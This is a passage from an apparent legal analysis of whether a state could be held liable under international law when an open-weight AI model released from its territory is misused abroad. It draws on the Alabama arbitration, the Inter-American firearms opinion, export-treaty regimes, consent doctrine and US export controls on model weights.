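The arbitrators held Britain responsible for only some of the Confederate cruisers. The *Sea King* left London as a merchant vessel, and the Confederates turned it into the cruiser *Shenandoah* near Madeira. The arbitrators unanimously found that Britain had not failed in its duties before the ship reached Melbourne, then in a British colony. The Confederates secretly enlisted men there. By three votes to two, the arbitrators found that the Melbourne authorities had been negligent, and held Britain responsible for everything the *Shenandoah* did after leaving on 18 February 1865. They unanimously found that Britain had not failed in its duties over five other cruisers, including the *Georgia* and the *Sumter*.

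The arbitrators barely explained why they treated the *Sea King* differently from the *Alabama*, referring only to "all the facts" about the *Sea King*'s departure and conversion. The place of conversion can't fully explain the difference, since the *Alabama* also took on its guns near a foreign island. The decisions probably differed because of what British officials could have known beforehand. The *Alabama* was built as a warship in Liverpool, where diplomats watched the work and complained about it repeatedly. The *Sea King* left London as an ordinary merchant vessel, and the arbitrators mentioned no warning about it.

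| Ship | What happened on British territory | Finding on Britain | Closest case involving a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* | A yard built it for war, despite warnings | Responsible | A developer releases a model adapted for attacks after officials have received specific warnings |
| *Florida* | A yard built it for war, and a colonial court cleared it | Responsible | The same, but a domestic authority has approved the release |
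| *Sea King* | It left London as a merchant ship | Not responsible | A developer releases a general-purpose model, and strangers alter it abroad |
| *Shenandoah* at Melbourne | It secretly enlisted men | Responsible for later acts | A company in A rents servers to the attackers after officials have received warnings about them |

On the facts given so far, the release in A looks like the case of the *Sea King*. The model is general-purpose, and the same command-line skill that would help the group attack a hospital also helps an administrator repair the hospital's network. The group fine-tunes the model in B, as the Confederates converted the ship near Madeira, and the release in A need not have revealed what the group intended.

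But testing can change what a government knows. Suppose that a report like the British and American assessment of K3 reaches A's officials before the release and shows the model completing an attack on a simulated company network. A would then find it harder to claim that it thought the model was harmless, particularly if foreign governments had sent the report to ask A to intervene, as the American diplomats did over the ship.

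K3 poses another problem for A because its safeguards were so weak that the group might not need to modify it. C could argue that the comparison with the *Sea King* fails because the ship needed work near Madeira before it could fight, whereas K3 was ready for use when it was released.

A would answer that a model can be capable of causing harm without having been made for that purpose. The American diplomats had identified a particular ship, whereas a test report identifies an ability but not who will misuse it or where. The treaty's first rule required reasonable ground to believe that the vessel was intended for war, and its provision on departure also required that the vessel had been specially adapted for war. A general-purpose model meets neither condition, even if its test results are alarming. A developer that trained a model to break into networks and published it for anyone to use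 would be much more like the Liverpool shipyard, although security professionals also want such tools.

The warnings are therefore relevant mainly to whether A could foresee the harm, and less to whether the model resembles a warship rather than a merchant ship. They could show that A should have considered some precaution, but the award does not support the conclusion that A had to stop every capable model from leaving its territory.

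The findings about Melbourne raise a separate problem for A. Britain was not at fault when the *Sea King* sailed, but it became responsible for the ship's later acts because of what Britain's colony allowed. Similarly, a blameless release would not protect A if the group in B later rented computing power from a company in A, C warned A's government about the group, and officials ignored the warning. This claim would also be easier to bring, because A would know who was using the model and the use would take place on A's territory.

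### The losses the arbitrators refused to pay for

The arbitrators awarded the United States a single sum of 15.5 million US dollars in gold. They rejected some of its claims, and those rejections are as instructive for C as the award.

The arbitrators voted three to two to award nothing for the cost of pursuing the Confederate cruisers, because they could not properly distinguish it from the general expense of fighting the war. They unanimously refused compensation for prospective earnings, which depended on "future and uncertain contingencies". They also removed double claims and limited freight claims to the net amount.

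Before considering the individual ships, the arbitrators excluded what became known as the indirect claims. The United States had sought compensation for higher insurance premiums, the transfer of American merchant ships to the British flag, and the cost of a longer war. Each of these losses depended on the decisions of many more people, such as insurers and shipowners, and the arbitrators held that international law provided no good basis for compensating them.

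C could expect its losses to be sorted in a similar way. The cost of restoring the hospitals' systems and compensation for patients injured because treatment stopped would be most like the destroyed ships and cargoes. A claim for the cost of police work to hunt the group could meet the objection that C has to pay for policing anyway. If insurers raised premiums for every hospital in C because of one attack, a claim for the increase would look very much like an indirect claim.

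Some of this is no longer law. Under the Commission's articles on state responsibility, compensation covers lost profits as far as the claimant can establish them, so a private hospital that could document the income it lost during the attack would have a better chance of compensation than an American shipowner had in 1872. But it is still the law that a state may be liable for an attack without being liable for everything that follows from it.

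### What the arbitration cannot show

The precedent's main weakness is that Britain had agreed to be judged by the rules. In the *Argument of Her Britannic Majesty's Counsel*, printed in The London Gazette on 4 October 1872, Britain's lawyers pointed out that their government had expressly refused to accept the three rules as the law in force when the ships sailed. It had agreed only that the arbitrators should assume it had undertaken to act on them.

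The *Alabama* was built and adapted for war in a British yard but could not attack or defend itself when it left. Counsel argued that any duty concerning such a ship had to come from a known rule of international law or from a promise Britain had made. They quoted Lord Stowell, a British judge, who held that general principles extend the law of nations only as far as nations have followed them in practice. Kenny objects to a general duty of diligence in cyberspace on similar grounds, because he finds too little state practice to support it.

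Despite their argument, the arbitration still shows how judges who have found a duty of due diligence might apply it to a private product that foreigners misuse. It cannot prove that such a duty exists for AI, so C needs other sources for that.

States later wrote a rule much like the first one into a 1907 convention on neutrality in naval war. But that convention concerns ships, and the law of neutrality otherwise left neutral states free to let private companies export arms. A would argue that states knew how to make an exception for warships and did not make one for other things that might be dangerous.

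Neutrality also explains why the standard was so demanding. Britain had obligations to both sides in an ongoing war, and the arbitrators required diligence in "exact proportion" to the risks that a failure would create for either side. They thought the circumstances called for "all possible solicitude". A state that hosts an AI developer in peacetime has made no such commitment. Releasing a model may endanger some people in C, but it will benefit others, including hospitals that use it, and a court would have to consider both the harm and the benefit.

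The largest difference may be practical. The yard was building one ship for one customer, and officials who acted in time could have kept it in port without interfering with the rest of British shipbuilding. When a developer publishes a file, the group in B is one of perhaps thousands of downloaders, most of them harmless, and A can't withhold the file from that group alone. To stop the group, A would have to delay the release for everyone or make the developer change the model first. Counsel for Britain also argued that international law had "appropriate remedies" for harmful acts that a neutral's subjects committed outside its jurisdiction. A could similarly point out that B can prosecute the group's members.

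### Smuggled guns and the Inter-American Court

A recent opinion on firearms avoids some of these difficulties because it concerns peacetime criminals, not wartime belligerents. Mexico has only one legal gun shop, which the army owns. Yet Just Security's *Firearms Trafficking Comes to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* cites US firearms bureau figures showing that 18,249 of the 25,884 firearms investigators traced in 2024 came from the United States. The article is partly one side's account, because its author is legal adviser to Mexico's foreign ministry.

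In 2021, Mexico sued American gun manufacturers in a US court, accusing them of negligent business practices that helped to arm drug cartels. The following year it also asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, to advise on what states and companies must do. The US Supreme Court threw out the lawsuit in 2025. *Human rights court calls on governments to crack down on weapons trafficking*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, explains that the judges relied on a federal law that protects gun makers from most liability for other people's crimes, so the intervening act helped the manufacturers under American law.

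The Inter-American Court took a different approach in Advisory Opinion OC-30/25, which it adopted on 3 December 2025 and issued on 5 March 2026. It held that states have a duty of due diligence regarding activities that may result in the illicit trafficking of firearms, as Neff (2026) reports in *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Issues Opinion on Illicit Firearms Trafficking*. This duty arises even though a trafficker must choose to smuggle the gun and a gunman must choose to fire it.

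The duty requires a state to supervise manufacturers and dealers and make sure they adopt measures to reduce the risk of human rights violations. Guns must carry marks that let investigators trace them, and states must cooperate. The court also requires risk assessments before imports or exports of arms. According to ICIJ, these must consider whether the weapons could undermine peace and security or help someone commit serious human rights violations. C would say that A should have made a similar assessment of the weights before releasing them.

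C would also need the duty to cover people outside the exporting state, and the opinion seems to establish this only in part. A duty to assess exports plainly covers harm abroad, because that is where the exported guns will do their damage. Just Security adds that states must provide effective judicial remedies, nationally and transnationally, when they fail in their duty of prevention, even if a third party did the harm. *The Inter-American Court's Warning Shot*, a post on EJIL: Talk!, takes this to include victims "harmed domestically or abroad".

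But a right to sue in the exporting state's courts is not quite the same as a right to protection from that state. According to the same post, Judge Ricardo Pérez Manrique wrote in a concurring opinion that the court had not sufficiently developed the question of extraterritorial responsibility. He thought a state that fails to regulate its arms industry may be responsible for violations committed abroad with weapons from that industry. His separate opinion suggests that the court did not clearly hold this itself.

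C could also rely on the same court's earlier opinion, from 2017, on the environment and human rights. The court accepted that people abroad may come under a state's jurisdiction when that state has effective control over the activities that caused them harm. This goes beyond the usual approach, under which a state owes human rights duties abroad only where it controls territory or persons. C would argue that A controlled the activity, because the developer published the model from A. A would reply that the attack caused the harm, and that it had no control over the attack. This dispute would not arise if a factory polluted a river, because the activity in the state of origin would itself do the damage.

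Even if C won this argument, the opinion would apply to few of the states that matter, and advisory opinions are not formally binding. The United States, the world's largest producer of firearms for civilians (Carrillo, Lowy and Fallin 2026), has signed the Convention but never ratified it. Canada has not joined, and arms-producing states in Europe and Asia cannot, because the treaty is open only to states in the Americas. Brazil is a party, so the opinion could affect its arms manufacturer Taurus. The opinion would be similarly limited for open-weight models, because neither the United States nor China is a party.

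Just Security counts 64 written submissions on Mexico's request, of which 62 supported Mexico. The two against came from the United States, the main producer, and an American gun industry trade association. C could cite the opinion as evidence that human rights law is moving toward its position, but would have difficulty presenting it as evidence of a custom that the United States accepts.

Lawyers disagree about how much the court decided on immunity for companies. The question could matter for AI if a state passed a law protecting developers from claims over misuse. Jonathan Lowy, who represented Mexico in its American lawsuit and heads a group that campaigns against the gun industry, told ICIJ that the opinion makes clear that the US law shielding gun makers is contrary to basic principles of human rights law. According to a post summarised on EJIL: Talk!'s *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*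 page, the court developed much of the reasoning but never directly answered whether such immunity is compatible with the Convention. This narrower reading seems safer, given Lowy's roles.

Guns are also easier to trace than model weights, and a broader reading of the opinion would not change that. Investigators can often use a gun's serial number to trace it from a crime scene to a shop. A model leaves no such mark on a hospital's network, and C may struggle to prove which model the group used once the group has altered its copy. Without that proof, C cannot connect A's failure to the damage, whatever a court thinks of intervening acts.

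Trafficking is also a crime in itself, so the exporting state has a specific act to prevent before any weapon is used. The group in B commits no crime by downloading a model that the developer offers to everyone, so A's police have no smuggler to catch. C could reply that no smuggler was needed because A allowed the developer to deliver the tool directly, and that the release was therefore the only stage at which A could have acted.

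### Complicity under article 16

C might accuse A of complicity instead of carelessness, especially if the attackers worked for a government. Article 16 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act, but only if the assisting state knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state had committed it.

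In the original example, the claim fails because the group in B is criminal and its attack is not an act of B. B may have committed a separate wrong by failing to stop the group, but publishing a model in A does not assist B in that failure.

Now suppose that B's intelligence service attacks the hospitals with the model. B has committed a wrongful act, but C still has to show that A assisted it, and a private company, not A, published the weights. Although a state can breach the duty to prevent by doing nothing, complicity requires a positive act of assistance, as the International Court of Justice held of complicity in genocide in its 2007 judgment in the Bosnian case. A's failure to stop the company would therefore not be enough.

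Knowledge would be a further obstacle. A must know the circumstances in which B is going to act, not just that some government might misuse a model that anyone can download. The Commission's commentary adds that A must give its help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. C would have to show less under due diligence, because a state can breach that duty by failing to notice a danger that it should have noticed.

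Complicity is still possible. If officials in A gave B's intelligence service an unreleased model, knowing that the service was preparing to attack C's hospitals, article 16 would fit well. But that would be a private transfer between governments, and those officials would probably have had no reason to publish the weights.

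## Release compared with exporting arms, waste, organisms and fuel

C could also describe what happened as an export. A company in A sent something dangerous abroad, A's government allowed it, and people in C suffered. States have agreed on rules for several kinds of dangerous export. None of these rules mentions AI models, but a court with no precedent on weights would probably consider them, as the Trail Smelter tribunal considered American cases about sewage.

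### Arms

The oldest rule favours A. In 1907 a peace conference at The Hague adopted two conventions on neutrality, one for land war and one for sea war. Under article 7 of both, a neutral state "is not called upon to prevent" the export, for either side, of arms, munitions or anything else that an army or fleet can use. The neutral government could not supply a belligerent with warships or ammunition, but a private company could sell shells to either side. The rule, read literally, would cover a capable model today. The freedom also extended beyond physical goods, since article 8 of the land convention allowed a neutral state to leave its telegraph cables and wireless equipment open to belligerents.

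A would argue that if a neutral state did nothing wrong by letting a company sell shells that an army was certain to fire, a state can hardly be at fault for letting a company publish a general-purpose model that a few criminals might misuse. C could fairly reply that its hospitals can't intercept downloads of the model, whereas the 1907 rule belonged to a system in which the other belligerent could protect itself by using its navy to stop neutral merchant ships and seize war goods bound for the enemy.

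The modern rule is much closer to what C wants. Under article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, a government must refuse to authorise an export if the transfer would breach a UN arms embargo or the state's other treaty obligations, or if it knows that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If article 6 does not forbid the export, article 7 requires the government to assess whether the arms would undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them to commit or assist serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. It must also consider ways to reduce these risks, and refuse if an "overriding" risk remains. The treaty does not define "overriding", and New Zealand declared that it would treat any substantial risk as enough.

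Like the Inter-American Court's firearms opinion, this shows that states can accept a duty to think ahead about what a foreign recipient will deliberately do.

The assessment would be hard to apply to a release, though. Officials who license a shipment of rifles know who is buying them and can look at how that army or police force has behaved. A release has no particular buyer, so officials could assess only the model and the world in general. Someone will almost certainly misuse any capable model, even though nearly all its users will not. Officials would therefore have to refuse every release if they asked whether misuse was possible, and would never refuse one if they asked whether the typical downloader was dangerous. The treaty does not help them choose a question between these two, because it covers conventional weapons, their ammunition and their parts, all of which are designed to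 do harm.

### Hazardous waste and prior informed consent

In 1988 thousands of drums of toxic waste from Italy turned up in the Nigerian port of Koko. Such scandals led to the Basel Convention of 1989, which requires prior informed consent. The exporting state must send the importing state written notice with details of the waste, or make the exporter do so. The importing state can agree, agree with conditions, refuse or ask for more information. The waste may not leave until the importing state has consented in writing and a contract provides for sound management of the waste.

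Even after the importing state consents, the exporting state must stop the shipment if it has reason to believe that the importer will mismanage the waste, and must ensure that the waste is returned if the parties cannot complete the contract. An amendment in force since 2019 forbids the countries it binds, most of them wealthy, from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones, even if the receiving government agrees. The waste regime would therefore give little support to a government in A that relied on other countries' enthusiasm for open models.

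C would favor the comparison with waste exports because in both cases a hazard may reach places that are badly equipped to deal with it. But the consent procedure for waste depends on the waste having one destination, and published weights could end up in any country. If A needed written consent from every country, one refusal would deprive all the others of the model. If A needed consent only from countries where somebody downloaded the file, it would learn which countries those were only after the downloads.

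A deeper problem is that the importer and the victim are different states. Under the Basel Convention, the government that agrees to take the waste represents the people who will live near it. In C's case, the weights go to B and the harm occurs in C, so even B's fully informed consent would not make the hospitals in C any safer. If a platform blocked downloads from C's territory at C's request, a group in B could still download the weights.

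Waste is also a poor match because hardly anybody wants it, so a treaty on useful products is a better comparison. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 applies prior informed consent to certain pesticides and industrial chemicals, which farmers and factories buy for good reasons. Each party records in advance whether it will accept imports of a listed chemical, and exporting parties must make their companies comply. A party that refuses imports must also stop making the chemical for use at home and importing it from anywhere else, so it can't use a safety procedure to protect its own manufacturers. If a similar convention covered models, C could refuse K3 only if it also gave up using the model, and it would still be exposed to everyone in B who had a copy.

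### Living modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 regulates the movement of living modified organisms between countries. These are organisms with a new combination of genes produced by modern biotechnology, such as a maize plant that makes its own insecticide. The protocol is the closest match for one feature of a release, which is that others can keep copying the model's weights, because a plant can also multiply after it leaves the exporter's control.

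The protocol separates planned movements from unplanned ones. Before the first planned shipment of a modified seed for sowing, the importing state must receive information about the seed and decide, based on a risk assessment, whether to let it in. Article 17 covers a release that leads, or may lead, to an organism unintentionally crossing a border, if the organism is likely to significantly harm biological diversity in the country it enters. The state of origin must notify the countries that may be affected as soon as it knows of the release. The notice must include what the state knows about the organism's traits, the date and circumstances of the release, the possible harm and ways to limit it, and a contact for further questions. The state must then consult those countries immediately so that they can decide how to respond.

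Most of that list could apply to a model with little change. C would want to know what K3 can do, when the weights became available and which defences work against it. Like a modified crop that can cross with wild relatives, a model can change after release, because anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it and pass on the result.

Modified plants spread across borders by a natural process, so they easily meet the International Law Commission's requirement of physical consequences. Model weights meet it less easily, because people have to copy them. A release resembles a planned movement because the developer wants people in other countries to have the file, but its effects are more like those of an unplanned movement because nobody can list the places where the copies will end up. The protocol has no procedure for a movement that combines the two.

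If a court borrowed article 17 anyway, that might not help C much. The article requires only notification and consultation, so A could meet it by promptly telling other governments what it knew, as Albania could have met its duty to warn. Article 16 would help C more because it requires measures to prevent unintentional movements, such as a risk assessment before an organism's first release.

### Fuel that other people burn

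No treaty requires the importing state's consent to a shipment of coal. C is interested in fossil fuels because of the International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 2025, which relied partly on customary international law. In paragraph 427, the court stated that a state's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, including through fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies, may be an internationally wrongful act. It stressed that the wrongful act is the breach of the duty to protect the climate, not the emission itself.

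An oil well in one country supplies drivers in many others, each of whom decides to drive. If the producing state can be responsible for the drivers' emissions, C has authority for holding a supplier responsible even when the harm depends on the free choices of millions of foreigners. The court did not expressly decide whether the producing state can be responsible for those emissions.

Several passages support the wider reading. In paragraph 94 the court included conduct that does not itself cause emissions, and mentioned production as well as consumption. It drew support from participants' answers to a question from Judge Cleveland. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), she asked at the end of the hearings in December 2024 what specific obligations bind states in whose jurisdiction companies produce fossil fuels. Most of those who answered said that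 obligations do not rest only with consumers and end users. The mention of exploration licences also supports the wider reading, because looking for oil emits little compared with burning it, so a licence to explore matters to the climate mainly because of the fuel burned later. IISD reads the opinion as requiring environmental impact assessments to count the emissions from burning the fuel. Caroline Foster (2025), a law professor at the University of Auckland, also concludes that states must do their utmost to limit climate change, including through action on production.

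There are good arguments for a narrower reading. Paragraph 94 defines the conduct the court would examine and does not find that all such conduct is unlawful. The court's example of a breach, in paragraph 428, is a state that fails to limit emissions caused by private actors "under its jurisdiction", and a driver on another continent is not under the oil-producing state's jurisdiction. The court also observed that science can determine each state's contribution to global emissions, partly from national reports. Those reports count fuel where people burn it, so attributing it to the producing state as well would count it twice.

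The wider reading seems stronger on what a state must assess than on what it must limit. A state that licenses an oilfield can hardly claim to have assessed the field's effect on the climate if it leaves out the burning of the oil. The opinion leaves open how far the state must then cut production for export.

Even on the wider reading, fuel differs from a model in a way that weakens C's case. Petrol emits carbon dioxide even when drivers use it exactly as the seller intended, so the state that licensed the well knows for certain that harm will follow. The hospitals in C suffer only because a small minority uses the model for crime. The court's reasoning about production therefore applies less naturally to open-weight models than to products whose ordinary use does damage.

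If investigators could prove that the group used the model from A to attack the hospital, C would have a shorter chain of causes to explain than a state that sues over climate change. The attack is a single event with identifiable victims, whereas no one can connect a particular barrel of oil with a particular flood. The International Court of Justice accepted that the causal link is more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution, though not impossible to establish.

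| Export | Known recipient | Consent of the receiving state | Copying after transfer | Possible recall | Beneficial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional arms | Usually, from the licence application | Not a general condition under the Arms Trade Treaty | No, each weapon has to be made | Sometimes, by seizure | Defence and policing |
| Hazardous waste | Yes | In writing, before export | No | Yes, the exporter may have to take it back | Little, apart from recycling |
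| Living modified organisms | For planned shipments only | Before the first planned shipment for release into the environment | Yes, by reproduction | Difficult once established | Farming |
| Fossil fuels | The first buyer | No special rule | No, burning uses them up | Not after burning | Energy |
| Open weights | Mostly not | No special rule | Yes, by anyone with a copy | No | Very wide, including defence against attacks |

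No row matches the last one in every respect. Organisms are the closest match on copying, fuel on the absence of any consent rule, and arms on harm that depends on a deliberate choice. C can't fairly combine the strictest rule from each row, because states accepted each rule for a hazard with particular features. Requiring written consent is reasonable when the exporter knows the destination, and requiring the exporter to take something back is reasonable when that thing stays in one place.

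### Why states needed treaties

A would instead conclude from the table that customary law did not already restrict dangerous exports, since governments would otherwise not have needed to negotiate separate treaties on weapons, waste, chemicals and organisms. Governments accepted narrow obligations for listed hazards and left everything else unrestricted. Of the two most important countries for open weights, China has joined all four treaties and the United States has joined none.

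A treaty and a customary duty can cover the same ground, but this argument, though serious, assumes they can't. A customary duty to take reasonable care does not specify whom an official must notify, what the letter must contain or how long to wait for an answer, and much of the Basel Convention consists of such details. States may write a treaty because a duty is too vague to administer. In its climate opinion, the United Nations court relied on the customary duty to prevent significant harm when it worked out how ambitious states' own targets under the Paris Agreement must be. The treaty did not replace the custom, and each helped to explain the other. A 2010 supplement to the Cartagena Protocol, on liability for damage from modified organisms, also expressly preserves the general rules on state responsibility.

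Arms exports provide some further support. In 2024 Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to order Germany to stop military exports to Israel. The court declined, but reminded all states of their obligations on transferring arms to parties to a conflict, to avoid the risk that the arms are used to violate the Genocide Convention or the Geneva Conventions. Those obligations come from treaties whose main subject is not trade, so a state can have duties about exports under a rule that does not mention them.

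The reply defeats the claim that the treaties prove custom irrelevant, but it doesn't show that custom covers exports of useful things in general. The Hague rule counts especially against C, because in 1907 states wrote down that a neutral had no duty to prevent arms exports, rather than just leaving them unregulated. Car makers, chemical companies and publishers also export products that some buyers will use to hurt people, and governments have not behaved as if they needed other states' permission for each one.

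The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention suggest how far customary law might go. They provide for notification and consultation when an activity carries a risk of significant harm, but they give the affected state no veto. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, as long as it takes the other state's interests into account. C could therefore claim more plausibly that A should have assessed the danger to other countries before letting the release proceed than that A needed C's consent.

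### What receiving states gain

The governments that A would have to think about do not all want protection from open models. Many want more of them.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, attributes this to unequal access to hardware. A 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which only 30 had graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run large models. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. A ministry in a country without such chips can't realistically train its own model. It can send its citizens' data to a foreign provider, or it can download a small open-weight model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that without open weights, communities in poorer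 regions risk exclusion from the benefits of AI.

Falling prices may weaken this argument. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so a poor country might buy access to a hosted model instead. Gomes answers that cheap access changes the kind of dependence without removing it. The ministry would no longer lack chips, but it would rely on a foreign company's platform and still send its data abroad.

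Gomes also argues that the benefits and risks are inseparable, since the weights that give a country independence also let users remove the safeguards. That is true of any one model, but less true of releases as a group. The models that run on a ministry's ordinary servers are small. A country without a suitable data centre would have to rent one, perhaps abroad, to run a model as large as K3, and would lose some of the independence it wanted. So a government could restrict the release of the most dangerous models while leaving many of the most useful ones alone. The safety report similarly suggests that benefits may outweigh the extra risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. It says this depends on the decision-makers' tolerance for risk, but in the test case the decision-makers are in A and some of the people who bear the risk are in C.

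Restriction could also make matters worse. Gomes expects that people who lose access without getting a supervised alternative will turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western regulation, where their activity is harder to monitor. The main evidence is about chips, including a network that smuggled at least 160 million US dollars' worth of Nvidia processors in 2024 and 2025. This shows that people evade controls on something they badly want, but it is only indirect evidence about weights, which are much easier to move than chips and which outsiders can use only after a developer has published or lost them.

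Governments' actions show this wish for independence. According to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen, shortly after the United States placed export controls on a closed American one. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, who expected calls for AI sovereignty to make much of the world prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" system that ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but it withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, as Sharma recounts.

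A downloaded model does not make a country independent for long. Sharma argues that the country still depends on its foreign supplier for the next release, which the supplier may withhold. Southeast Asian developers have hedged by building their regional models on both American and Chinese ones. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, had already noted that wide adoption of Chinese models could change whom other countries rely on.

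On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which made the danger of losing access less theoretical. The draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so it fell well short of a ban. Even so, The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes anxiety that Beijing might cut off tools that start-ups and research institutions abroad had come to depend on. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open weights.

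The law treats these two kinds of loss differently. A research institute abroad that loses access to the next model has no claim under the no-harm rule, because states have no general customary duty to share their technology. C could at least argue that the rule covers patients injured in an attack. A government that considered only its legal exposure would therefore have a reason to restrict release too much. A court could correct for this by counting the benefits of release to other countries when it decides what care was reasonable.

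### Whether a welcome is consent

A might go further and treat the enthusiasm as a defence. Under article 20 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state's act does not wrong another state that validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. If C's digital ministry runs K3, its universities teach with it, and its prime minister has praised open models at a summit, A would argue that C accepted the risk along with the benefits.

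The Commission's commentary makes consent hard to establish. A state must have actually expressed its consent, and it is not enough that it would have agreed if asked. C's universities and companies can't consent for the state, and it is very doubtful that a city government could, so Rio's decision to build on Qwen would not bind Brazil. The prime minister can speak for C, but praising open models in general is not consent to the release of a particular one.

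Consent also depends on what the consenting government knows. Prior informed consent under the Basel and Rotterdam conventions requires the exporter's side to supply information first, and a government that has seen no test results doesn't know what it is accepting. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out that, without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some official judgments about which models are safe to release may be wrong. If A's own experts could misjudge the model, C's summit speech hardly reflected an informed decision about it.

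A would have more trouble with the limits of the consent. C complains that A failed to take reasonable care. Even if C had clearly said that it wanted the weights published, it would not necessarily have wanted them published without a test, just as a patient who agrees to an operation does not agree to careless surgery.

But consent could defeat the claim on stronger facts. Suppose C's government read the British and American assessment of K3 before the release, and its foreign minister then wrote to A asking it to publish as planned. A would have express consent, from someone with authority, to a particular release with known risks. C would be unlikely to recover for a danger described in the assessment, though it might still complain if A had concealed something worse.

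Such a letter would protect A only against C. Consent from B, or from any other state that wanted the model, would not affect C's rights. In the climate opinion, however, the United Nations court held that states owe the duty to protect the climate to the international community as a whole, so even an uninjured state may demand that a breach stop. The court relied on the common interest in shared resources such as the atmosphere and the high seas. The hospital networks belong to people in C, so the ordinary rule that C can give up only its own claim seems to fit better.

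A more realistic case may fall between general praise and a signed letter. A proposes a test before every release, but drops the proposal after C's diplomats lobby against it because their start-ups want the next model quickly. C has not consented to any release, and there may not yet have been one to consent to. However, under the rule of estoppel, international law sometimes prevents a state from going back on a clear position after another state has relied on it to its detriment. A would have to show that C's objection was clear and that A dropped the test because of it. The second point would be hard to prove if A's own developers had lobbied just as hard.

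Even if none of this amounts to consent, C's attitude can still be evidence of what a reasonable government in A would have done. Article 10 of the Commission's articles on prevention lists factors for balancing the interests of the states involved, including the activity's advantages for the state of origin and the potential harm to the state likely to be affected. The list doesn't mention advantages for the affected state, probably because people downwind of a smelter rarely benefit from it, but the list is open and a court could add them. C's hospitals may have used the same model to find flaws in their own software before the group attacked. A could then ask the court to weigh that benefit when judging A's decision to allow the release, even though C never consented to the release.

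## Publication as an export in export control law

C's fourth premise is that A had reasonable means of preventing the harm. If A replied that no government can police what companies put on the internet, C would point to export control law, which already lets officials stop a company from sending certain kinds of knowledge abroad. US export control law is the most relevant because the US government has applied it to AI models.

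### How information becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial items that also have military or similar uses. An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the United States, so emailing a controlled chip design to a factory in Germany is an export, just as shipping a machine there is. The regulations also recognise a "deemed export", in which nothing crosses a border. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a colleague from India who is on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The same applies to source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not to object code, the form a computer runs.

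These rules would make ordinary science impossible if they applied to everything, so they exempt published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, unclassified technology or software falls outside the export rules once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example by posting it on a public website.

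Under the exemption for published information, a company can post a design for the whole world without a licence, but it may need one to email the same design to a single foreign customer. This makes sense for information that is already public, since a licence for one recipient would protect nothing. The exemption is harder to justify for the first posting, which both sends the information abroad and exempts it from control.

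The exemption for published material has two exceptions, one for some encryption software and one for certain gun files. A file posted online remains under control if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm or its frame. C would like this exception, because a gun file, like a set of weights, does nothing until a stranger uses it. The comparison is limited because a gun file has one purpose and a general-purpose model has thousands. Still, the gun-file exception shows that the exemption is a policy choice, which officials can narrow by amending a regulation.

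### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The US government first put model weights on its control list in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, a threshold meant to cover the next generation of models. Officials would normally refuse the licence. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries could use an exception for most destinations if they met security conditions. The rule also covered closed models trained abroad, on the ground that developers needed chips made with American technology to train them.

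BIS explained that a single leak could be extremely dangerous. A terrorist group that obtained the weights of an advanced model might gain permanent access to all the model's capabilities. The group might gain the same access if the developer published the weights, but BIS required no licence for open-weight models.

BIS exempted open-weight models because none was then known to have passed the threshold, and the best ones were weaker than the best closed models. It also judged that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks, citing small research groups that study safety and small companies that had built translation tools. Closed models weaker than the strongest open one were exempt too, since there would be no reason to steal them.

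The National Law Review gives a more legal explanation: the new control could not cover published weights because published software is outside the regulations altogether. The difference matters to C. If the exemption left officials no choice, their inaction is little evidence of how they saw the risk. If they weighed the risk and chose not to act, A could cite a similar decision as evidence of care. Both explanations are probably true, but BIS also promised to keep monitoring open-weight models and to consider action if the risks grew, so it does not seem to have thought it was permanently barred from acting.

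A decision of this kind also goes out of date. By July 2026, K3 matched Fable 5 on one test of command-line work. A government still relying in late 2026 on a comparison from January 2025 would have trouble showing that it had kept its assessment current.

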